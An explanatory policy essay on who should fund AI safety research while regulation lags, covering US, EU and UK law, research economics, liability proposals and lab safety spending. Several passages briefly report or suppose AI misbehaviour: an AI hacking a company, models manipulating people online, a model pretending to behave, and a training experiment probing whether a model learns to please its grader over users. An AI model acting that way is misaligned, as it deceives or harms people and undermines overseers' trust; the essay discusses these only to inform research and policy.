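# Who Should Fund AI Safety Research While Regulation Lags: Companies, Governments or Independent Funders

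## The funding question and the state of the law

AI safety research is work to find, measure, explain or reduce harm from AI systems, from bias and misuse to loss of human control. The companies that build the systems, philanthropic donors and governments all fund it, and people disagree about which of them ought to pay while there are still few binding rules on the most capable systems. Some want the companies to start paying now, because they have the money, the models and the people who understand the models, and because a statute that takes effect in 2028 would come too late to help find flaws in products on sale today. Others object that a company has a stake in what such research finds, so the evidence it funds about itself may be biased in its favor. Even if the evidence is sound, the legislators, courts and customers who most need to believe it have a reason to doubt it.

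The practical case for company money rests largely on access. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on an OpenAI policy blueprint, Khan (2026) observes that testing a leading model requires access to it, up-to-date methods and the developers' own staff, none of which the US government currently has. Khan thinks the government could acquire them, so the argument is more about speed than principle. President Trump made the point more bluntly in September 2026, when six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. He told reporters that the models are "very complex" and that outsiders have trouble getting into them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* records these remarks and his praise for the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

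Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, replied two months later, in effect, that no industry gets to police itself. Her reply came in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), her office's announcement of a proposed federal law called the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff had already drawn a parallel with social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), arguing that Congress left the platforms to regulate themselves and that this failed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) took the same position when it and a coalition of consumer and safety organisations asked the Senate to require independent audits of AI models. They were all arguing about who should write the rules and check compliance, rather than who should fund research. But their argument also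 applies to funding, because a rule against dangerous models requires evidence about which models are dangerous, and somebody has to pay for that evidence.

### Basic terms

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Khan counts roughly five such developers in the United States. Legislators need a more precise definition and tend to use a dollar threshold. ArcaMax reported that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, set its duties for "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Those duties would not apply to a small company below the threshold, even if its model were dangerous.

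The meaning of "safety" also varies, so a pledge to "fund safety research" could cover the whole field or only part of it. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint limits the term to catastrophic risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development), which leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. Khan calls this narrowing defensible, because those are the risks that could lead to catastrophe, but also convenient, because it shifts the burden from developers towards government.

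A conflict of interest exists when a researcher or funder stands to gain or lose from what the research finds, even if they act scrupulously. Anthropic, for example, has a documented stake. Its prospectus for a public share offering, according to a Reuters report that Duball cites, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, so research into whether chatbots do harm can affect the value of its shares. The company also circulated a draft federal AI bill to lawmakers, and the draft leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it weaker than a rival bill already before Congress and read it as a win for the company's business interests over its safety concerns. That is one critic's inference about motive, and outsiders have no good way to test it, which is a large part of why conflicts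 of interest cause trouble even where nobody has behaved badly. A safety charity also has a conflict if its donors give because they fear AI, since it stands to lose from a finding that the fear was misplaced.

### Four roles that the debate runs together

Arguments about "industry funding" and "independent research" often treat four separate roles as one: supplying the money, choosing the projects, doing the work, and controlling both access to the models and what gets published. A single organisation can hold all four, or each can belong to a different organisation.

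Suppose a company sets aside a million dollars to study whether its chatbot can talk people out of their savings. It could fund its own safety team, which would have full access to the model and study whatever worried management, while the legal department decided whether anyone outside saw the results. It could fund a university under a contract that lets the company set the question and veto the paper, while the professors run the experiment. Or it could give the money to an outside panel that chooses among open applications, and agree in writing that the winner keeps access to the model for two years and can publish without the company's permission. The company pays in all three cases, but only the panel's terms let an embarrassing result reach the public without the company's consent.

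Conversely, if a charity pays for the same study but the researchers use an ordinary customer account to reach the chatbot, the company can close the account. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, has asked Congress for a legal safe harbour for people who research generative AI platforms. It argues that companies test their models before release but test them inadequately afterwards, and that without independent research nobody knows whether the systems in use are safe. A safe harbour would cost almost nothing, and for some projects it might do more for independence than a grant would.

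The September accord shows how companies can fund safety work that outsiders carry out. Each of the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI) is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to dates the White House published on 3 December 2026. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

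Control over publication is easier to overlook. OpenAI's blueprint would have companies publish reports on how they test for severe risks, with redactions for security and trade secrets. Khan objects that the company would write both the safety framework and the report, and would decide what to withhold on grounds broad enough to cover almost anything. The yearly independent audit wouldn't fix this, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan proposes that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator.

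### What "regulator" can mean

Governments are the usual alternative funders, but people use the word "regulator" for government bodies with different jobs. A rule-making agency issues binding requirements and punishes breaches. It usually orders companies to produce evidence and commissions little research itself. A state research institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, employs scientists who test models, but it can't compel a company to do anything. A research council, such as the US National Science Foundation, gives grants and leaves the research to universities. The Great American AI Act draft would have used the foundation for a grant programme to broaden participation in AI research among institutions outside the top 100 in federal research spending, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Such a grant pays for a professor's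 time but doesn't provide access to a company's model.

A legislature can also turn one kind of body into another, such as an evaluator into a rule-maker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory before release but give it no power to block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would go much further and let CAISI require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

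### How far the law lags

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's arrival and binding rules that fit it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first American state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety took effect in California on 1 January 2026, a little over three years later. Proposed rules can stop fitting the technology before Congress votes on them. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that the proposals of an earlier congressional task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete", partly by the technology's progress. Even after a statute passes, putting it into practice may take years. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

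Congress had enacted no frontier AI law by 4 December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim and colleagues now count three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

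| Proposal | Status | Who tests the models | Distinctive power or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan's revision) | Not enacted | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Not enacted | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, developer liability, limits on the growth of capabilities |

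Choosing a tester raises the same question as choosing a funder, because a private verifier's independence depends on who selects and pays it. Khan suggests that with so few frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties, although only one sponsor is a Republican. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill is signed. If the president signed it on January 1, 2027, companies would not face those measures until July 2028.

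Until Congress acts, the federal government is relying on arrangements with no statutory basis. Khan describes an executive order of June 2026 as a scheme of voluntary preclearance for new models. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, so oversight may be tighter in practice than the law requires. The September accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement mechanism. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but listed questions it leaves open.

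California has gone furthest among the states. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* identifies it as the first state statute of its kind. Large developers must write their own safety frameworks, publish and follow them, issue transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who report violations. According to OpenAI, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share SB 53's core requirements, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

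The European Union has the broadest binding law, but it also lagged behind the technology. CSIS recounts that lawmakers scrambled to rework the AI Act when generative models appeared. As adopted in 2024, the Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a model is presumed to fall into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the 2024 timetable, these duties apply from August 2025, and the European Commission can fine model developers from August 2026. The Commission may also demand access to a model to evaluate it, so the company does not fully control who has access.

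Britain has a well-known state institute for testing models but no statute on frontier models. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that apart from sector-specific and emergency laws there was "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Buyers thought this overstated the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit, but the law does not ban development. This was the position in early October 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham was promising to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to develop a global code on AI.

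A company can comply with the Californian and European laws without funding any research beyond tests of its own products. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists no duty to spend on research. The closest provision is a plan for CalCompute, a public computing platform for researchers, but this is a state project that developers don't have to fund. The EU's AI Act doesn't require model developers to spend on research either. Hashim and colleagues mention no such requirement in their comparison of the three American bills, and the dated commitments under the White House accord don't specify an amount of money.

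These laws do require testing. Testing counts as safety research because it measures harm, but it yields facts about one company's model, and the company usually writes them up. Methods that work on any company's model are harder to find. Khan notes that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or how much AI is accelerating its own development, yet OpenAI's blueprint would require companies to evaluate both. The blueprint leaves CAISI to invent the measures with the firms that CAISI would be measuring. Legislators who adopt such duties will depend on research that they have not required any company to fund. Proposals for levies, tax credits and spending rules try to fill this gap.

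## Why companies fund some safety research, but less than society needs

Frontier AI companies pay for some safety research that no law requires, because they get part of the benefit. For example, a chatbot that makes up fewer facts is easier to sell. But much of the benefit goes to others, including their rivals, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for that part. Economists described this problem for research in general around 1960, and most of their explanation applies to AI safety.

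### Findings that rivals can use for free

A public good benefits many people whether or not they paid for it, so private buyers fund too little of it. Research findings are often public goods. If a company discovers how to stop a model from deceiving its users and publishes the method, its competitors can use the method too, without leaving any less of it for the company that paid. Economists call such benefits spillovers, and the San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) describes how other firms can "free-ride" on them.

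The economist Richard Nelson argued for public support of science in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959). A private market will supply too little research when it is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it. Kenneth Arrow gave three reasons to expect this in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). Research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Whoever makes a discovery can capture only part of its value, because using a finding tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Finally, charging for a finding keeps some people from using it, even though their use would add almost no cost.

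Arrow's example was a metal that turns out to resist high heat. Everyone who later uses the metal for its heat resistance benefits from the discovery, and so does a chemist who tests related metals, but no workable patent law would let the discoverer charge them all. Arrow expected the funding shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research. He concluded that the government, or some other body that doesn't have to make a profit, would need to pay.

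Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety. Some safety research makes small improvements to established techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies have refined that technique extensively because it also improves their products. Other research would start almost from scratch, such as work on AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees. Trout strongly suspects that companies undersupply this kind of research because it costs a lot up front, may fail, and would produce ideas that anyone could copy.

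None of this proves that a government or a charity would spend the money well. Nelson later came to think that economists rely too heavily on "market failure". In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he stood by most of his earlier paper but argued that showing one institution works badly does little to explain why another works well. Universities suit basic research partly because they usually publish what they find. The case for any other funder of AI safety likewise has to show what that funder would do well.

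### Harm to outsiders and damages nobody can pay

Companies also underinvest because some of the harm that safety research could prevent falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images of people made without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

Courts can make the company pay some of this cost in damages, but only up to what it owns. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it can't pay what it owes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) summarises the legal economist Steven Shavell's point that such a party will disregard any liability above its assets. A company worth $50 billion would lose everything in either a $50 billion disaster or a $5 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the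 larger one.

Whether AI companies could pay for a disaster they caused depends on how large it is. Using 2025 figures, Trout judged that the largest technology firms could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, but that several AI startups probably could not. To his surprise, he concluded that companies' inability to pay damages was not the industry's main problem. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, an October 2025 article on the Oxford Business Law Blog, considers a disaster more like the COVID-19 pandemic, which he says cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. That is 800 times Trout's figure, and no AI company could pay it.

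### The race

Trout thinks competition for market share does more damage than judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay for all the harm it causes. A company that moves staff and computing power from capabilities to safety may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but none wants to go first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this with three companies moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every domain. The transition takes 18 months if the companies race and 69 months if they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Gan assumed the 18 months, taking it and a 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that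 the model would reproduce it. The 69 months is the model's result, but it depends on those inputs.

Gan's model also implies that spending more on safety research alone would reduce risk much less than slowing down. If every company raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The common rule on speed would cut it to about 4%. Much of this gap comes from an assumption that safety research has steeply diminishing returns, so that quadrupling its computing power makes knowledge accumulate only one and a half times as fast. If extra money bought more knowledge than that, research would compare better with slowing down.

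### A simple model of the shortfall

Let x be the yearly spending on some body of safety research, in billions of dollars, and suppose that it brings society a benefit of a·ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of spending then adds the same benefit, so the first dollars add the most. One more dollar brings a/x dollars of benefit, so society should keep spending until x = a, where the last dollar brings exactly one dollar of benefit.

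The company captures only a share s of the benefit. Its return on one more dollar is s·a/x, and it stops spending when that return falls to one dollar, at x = s·a. If a is $10 billion and s is 10%, the best amount for society to spend is $10 billion, but the company spends $1 billion. The other $9 billion would have produced about $23 billion in benefits.

| Share of the benefit the company captures (s) | Company's spending | Benefit to society of the next dollar |
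|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2 billion | $50 |
| 10% | $1 billion | $10 |
| 30% | $3 billion | $3.33 |
| 100% | $10 billion | $1 |

These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured s for AI safety research. For research and development in general, the essay *R and D is a huge externality so why do markets do so much* refers to a private share of about 2%. It also reports that the private sector spends $463 billion a year and the public sector $138 billion. Both facts fit the model, because a small share of an enormous benefit can justify a lot of spending. A large corporate research budget therefore doesn't show that the company is spending enough.

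The value may also be far above $10 billion. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if benefits to future generations are ignored. For the United States, that would be roughly $300 billion. This figure covers every way of reducing the risk, so it is a rough upper limit on what research could use. It also depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how well the spending works, which people dispute.

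### When a donor's money adds nothing

Suppose a donor gives $300 million a year to the same research. The company still wants total spending to reach $1 billion, because beyond that point an extra dollar earns it less than a dollar. It therefore cuts its own budget from $1 billion to $700 million. Total spending on the research stays the same, and the donor has in effect given the company $300 million to spend on something else. When one funder's money causes another to spend less, the effect is called crowding out. A donor who gave $1.5 billion would reduce the company's spending to zero and raise the total by only $500 million.

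*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) derives the same pattern in a more detailed model, in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses. When the supplier spends more on safety, the businesses spend less. Total investment stays the same until the supplier has replaced everything the businesses would have spent, and only then rises. The model covers ordinary failures, such as toxic replies and bad advice, but not catastrophes.

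Safety work by businesses that adapt a general-purpose model can also crowd out safety work by the model's developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a weak safety standard that applies only to those businesses. The developer knows that they must meet the standard anyway, so it does less safety work itself, and the final product can end up less safe than without the rule. Tsoy's model doesn't produce this result, apparently because it treats competition, fees and the cost of safety differently. Both papers are theoretical, so settling the disagreement requires data on how companies respond. In Laufer and colleagues' model, suitable standards for both the developer and the businesses avoid the problem and can leave everyone better off.

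The complete offset in the $300 million example depends on strong assumptions. The company must see the donor's research as a perfect substitute for its own, know about it in time to adjust its budget, and be able to use the results. If only half of the donor's money duplicates company work, the company cuts $150 million and total spending on safety research rises by $150 million.

Donations can't crowd out company spending on some research, because a company won't fund a study if it would gain nothing from it or lose by it. A study of whether its chatbot makes some users more delusional could be one example, and work on how to verify an international treaty limiting AI is another. The logarithmic model omits this case because it makes the first dollar so valuable that a company with any share of the benefit will fund something. Real projects have start-up costs, and a company won't begin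 one if its share of the benefit doesn't cover them.

Outside money can also lead companies to spend more. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing research, emphasises that open, exploratory research complements and guides companies' applied research. In the model, such research would raise a. If publicly funded researchers found a better way to look inside neural networks and a rose from $10 billion to $12 billion, the company's own spending would rise from $1 billion to $1.2 billion.

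### What raises the company's share

Customers give companies their most dependable commercial reason to invest in safety. Tsoy uses the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. The supplier still tends to underinvest, because it negotiates a fee with each agency separately and collects only part of the agencies' combined gain. Trout expects companies to put serious effort into reducing fabricated answers, since the firm that solved the problem would have a large advantage over its competitors.

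He doesn't expect the same for rare catastrophes. A customer can notice fewer invented facts, but can't notice that the chance of a disaster has fallen from one in a thousand to one in two thousand. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to be a higher priority. The survey measures researchers' opinions, not companies' spending. *AI safety has 12 months left* is more pessimistic and says that "safety lost the market", after a bet that users, regulators and investors would reward it. That may be true of safety as a brand, but companies can still sell reliability. It is better to treat s as a different number for each kind of research, fairly high for everyday errors and close to zero for some catastrophic risks.

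Reputation also gives companies a reason to care about safety, but each company shares part of its reputation with the rest of the industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators realised that one careless firm could ruin the business for all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, conducts research and collects good practice. Its inspections now affect what operators pay for insurance. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but it began only after an accident and had the backing of a federal regulator that could revoke licences. Trout also cites the view that such arrangements last only while the industry fears stricter rules. A shared reputation is a public good, so an AI company that cuts corners can benefit from its competitors' care.

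Liability and the fear of new laws increase the share of safety research's benefits that a company captures, because they make harm more expensive for the company. A tax credit would instead lower the cost of the research. Patents and secrecy also increase the company's share, but Arrow noted that the more of a finding's value a firm keeps for itself, the less use society gets from it. Nelson reports that patent holders in some fields have used patents on basic science to keep competing researchers out. A company that kept a good safety method to itself would have more reason to pay for the work, but its rivals' models would stay as dangerous as before.

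### Does outside safety research help without rules?

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, posted in September 2026 on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, applies the crowding-out argument to AI safety. It assumes that companies fund safety work until another dollar spent on it would earn them only as much as a dollar spent on capability research. The post concludes that safety work that is commercially useful to companies has an impact of "roughly zero", whether it happens inside or outside a company, because someone would have done it anyway. It makes an exception for people who care about the problem and do the work better than commercial incentives would require.

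Safety research also competes with capability research for the company's money. If a dollar of capability research earns the company $2, it will fund safety research only while each additional dollar earns at least as much, so it stops at $500 million instead of $1 billion. A fiercer race therefore reduces safety spending by raising the return on capability research, even if s stays the same.

The argument is a useful warning to donors, but "roughly zero" is too strong as a general estimate. The author offers no data to show that companies balance their budgets this precisely. Even if a company would have produced the same result six months later, having it earlier is useful because models change so quickly. A company might also have kept the result private, while a university would publish it for every developer. And if legislators and customers don't believe a company, its own test of a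 model can't fully replace an independent one.

The post also makes a more speculative argument about warning signs. The author describes a cycle, similar to a thermostat, in which frightening incidents make companies and governments more careful, which leads to fewer incidents, after which they relax again. On this view, a donor who pays to prevent visible incidents may achieve little, because the incidents would have prompted someone else to act. The main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI hacked a company. The author believes it gave companies a much stronger commercial interest in safety. The nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island also fits the pattern.

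But the thermostat argument holds only if governments respond in time, and the author admits that they may respond late or too weakly. The author also admits that safety that looks adequate can hide a model that only pretends to behave. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, which would leave a legislature almost no time to respond. The author still thinks more warning signs would be "great", and suggests that companies should perhaps not yet use techniques for containing untrustworthy models. That means accepting a lot of risk for a political reaction that may not come. The case for funding work that companies neglect, such as treaty verification or more ambitious approaches to alignment, doesn't depend on the thermostat argument.

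Some safety advocates worry instead that, without rules, only cautious companies will adopt the methods that safety researchers develop. Adopting them would slow those companies down, letting reckless companies get ahead and attract more investment. Good safety research combined with weak regulation could therefore leave the most reckless company in the lead.

This argument depends on safety methods being costly to use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more useful, so companies had good reason to adopt it. The argument is more plausible for long pre-release tests or limits on what a model may do, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes a risk of losing market share to less cautious competitors. Even there, the report notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although evidence that the measures work over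 the long term is limited. In Gan's model, when one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow part of the way to that pace rather than speeding up.

An experiment suggests that cautious companies may also copy reckless ones. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players were more likely to choose unsafe moves after their opponent had done so, or when they had fallen behind. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the planned hypotheses, and AI executives may behave differently from people playing a short game. If companies do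 behave this way, uneven adoption of safety methods won't last, because the careful companies will become less careful. Either way, the worry is a better reason to make adoption compulsory than to cut research, since a regulator can't require a method that nobody has developed.

### Making companies liable for their rivals' disasters

Friedman proposes a legal change that would give companies a stake in each other's safety. Under shared residual liability, if a frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay a larger share. Friedman suggests estimating each company's risk with a formula that includes computing power and revenue from AI products, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits uses financial measures to set each bank's payments. The scheme resembles state funds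 in which insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor.

Suppose a rival has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that would leave $400 billion in unpaid damages, and your company would owe a quarter of that. Your expected cost is $100 million a year. If you have developed a method that would halve the rival's risk, giving it away saves you $50 million a year. Without shared liability, giving it away would only help a competitor. In the model, shared liability raises s because the company captures some of the benefit of making other companies' AI models safer. Friedman expects companies to respond by monitoring one another, setting up mutual insurance, and agreeing to develop and share alignment tools.

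Some details of the scheme could weaken this effect. A formula based on computing power and revenue mostly measures size, so a large company that did excellent safety research might still owe the largest share. A disaster on the scale of COVID-19 could also cost more than the industry's combined wealth, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to sue. Friedman says the scheme could not eliminate catastrophic risk by itself.

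It is also unclear how strongly companies in a race respond to the threat of a huge bill for an accident. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. In the race experiment, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe moves. But both risks were already high, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of moving from almost no liability to some.

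Trout would instead require the companies to carry insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a single insurer that they own together. The insurer would pay for accidents at any of them, so it could fund safety research and benefit whichever company used the results. He doesn't expect it to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' existing products. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although he states that it did not fund his research. Arrow pointed out decades earlier that insurance weakens customers' motivation to prevent losses, as a fire policy does for a property owner. The AI companies' insurer would need to inspect them closely enough to make up for that.

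Liability can also give a company a reason not to look for problems. An internal study that finds a danger may help a future plaintiff show that the company knew about it. Trout notes that critics of insurance have documented insurers encouraging clients to hide information to avoid liability. Outside researchers don't have that reason to keep quiet, but they need access to the company's models and must be able to publish what they find.

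## Safety research inside AI companies

Staff at a frontier AI company already have the access that outside researchers must ask for. They can start a safety study as soon as a manager approves it, without waiting for a law or a grant. But a manager can cancel it just as quickly, so in-house research is risky to depend on while there are few rules.

### What insiders can study

In the research agenda for its in-house institute, Anthropic (2026) repeated its earlier view that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. The company has an interest in believing this, but part of its case is hard to dispute. Its August 2026 risk report describes a "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company is keeping Model 2 for internal use. Outside researchers therefore can't buy access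 to it, however much funding they have.

Staff can also study a model at different stages of its training. Suppose they suspect that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a grader scores highly, is teaching their model to please the grader instead of its users. They could take copies from different points in one training run, tell each copy that the grader favors one answer and users prefer another, and see which answer it gives. If later copies chose the grader's answer more often, that would be evidence that the training caused the change. Outsiders who have only the finished model couldn't run this experiment without the company's help.

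Other research questions are about how an AI company itself works. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses unpublished internal data to show that AI is already speeding up AI development. According to Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean developers' forum, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on a single internal platform at Anthropic in August 2026, and people reviewed agents' actions about 50 times a week. A university studying how people supervise AI agents has no system of its own on that scale.

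The companies also have a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A government with enough money could rent some of the rest, but it would still need the companies' permission to study their unreleased models.

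A company can also apply its safety team's findings directly to its products. For example, the team might discover that some harmful training data can get past screening and make a model misaligned (likely to act against its developers' intentions). The team could then help fix the screening before the next training run. An outside team would first have to persuade the company to listen.

AI companies that fund safety research sometimes publish unwelcome findings about their own models. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, cites, for example, Anthropic's assessment of incidents in which its models manipulated people on the internet. But one published example doesn't show how many other findings the companies withheld.

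In-house work can also be weak when nobody is hiding anything. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* argues that, even with the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The conclusion could still be correct. But Anthropic's staff had all the access they needed and still made an argument that outsiders found unconvincing, so in-house work needs outside review even when the researchers have full access.

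### How much companies spend on safety

The most precise figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). It published the estimate that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company chose to track computing power partly because it is among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify.

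The 6% is a share of the computing power Anthropic uses for research and development, so it leaves out what the company uses to serve customers. It also covers only about a week. If safety work uses 6 units of computing power out of 100, and the next week the company starts a training run that needs another 50, the safety share falls to 4% even though the safety team's work hasn't changed. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together, and it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor them.

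Park says that to check the estimate, outsiders would need Anthropic to publish its category definitions alongside the results, and someone to rerun the sorting software on a random sample. Park and EconoTimes disagree about what a second figure in the report, 12%, measures. Park takes it to be safety's share of AI-led research, while EconoTimes takes it to be the share of research computing power that goes to AI-driven work, whether or not that work concerns safety.

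The share of research that a company reports as safety research depends heavily on how it defines the term, because one project can make a model both safer and more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a strict rule for audits that would count any work with a capability benefit as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would then count as capability research, because it makes models more useful. A company with a looser rule could honestly call the same work safety research and report a higher share.

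Safety's reported share also depends on the total it is measured against. Dean and Larsen describe a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for software that monitors for misuse. The remaining 28% serves customers or sits idle. If all the "other research" is safety research, the company could accurately report that safety gets 4% of its total computing power, about 6% of its research computing power, or 8% of the total if it also counts the monitoring software.

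In a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, though she called her estimate rough. She also wrote that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money spent on making the systems more powerful. By comparison, Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 employees by November, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. But job titles are a poor guide to who does safety work. An engineer who spends half the week making a model refuse dangerous requests may not have "safety" in their title, and a company can enlarge its safety team by moving people into it without changing what they do.

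The third measure is publications. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. He used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, and then estimated how each company's safety share had changed over time. To his surprise, Anthropic's share had fallen. OpenAI's had risen, and DeepMind's had risen slightly. He warned that his measure had a dubious connection to what he wanted to know.

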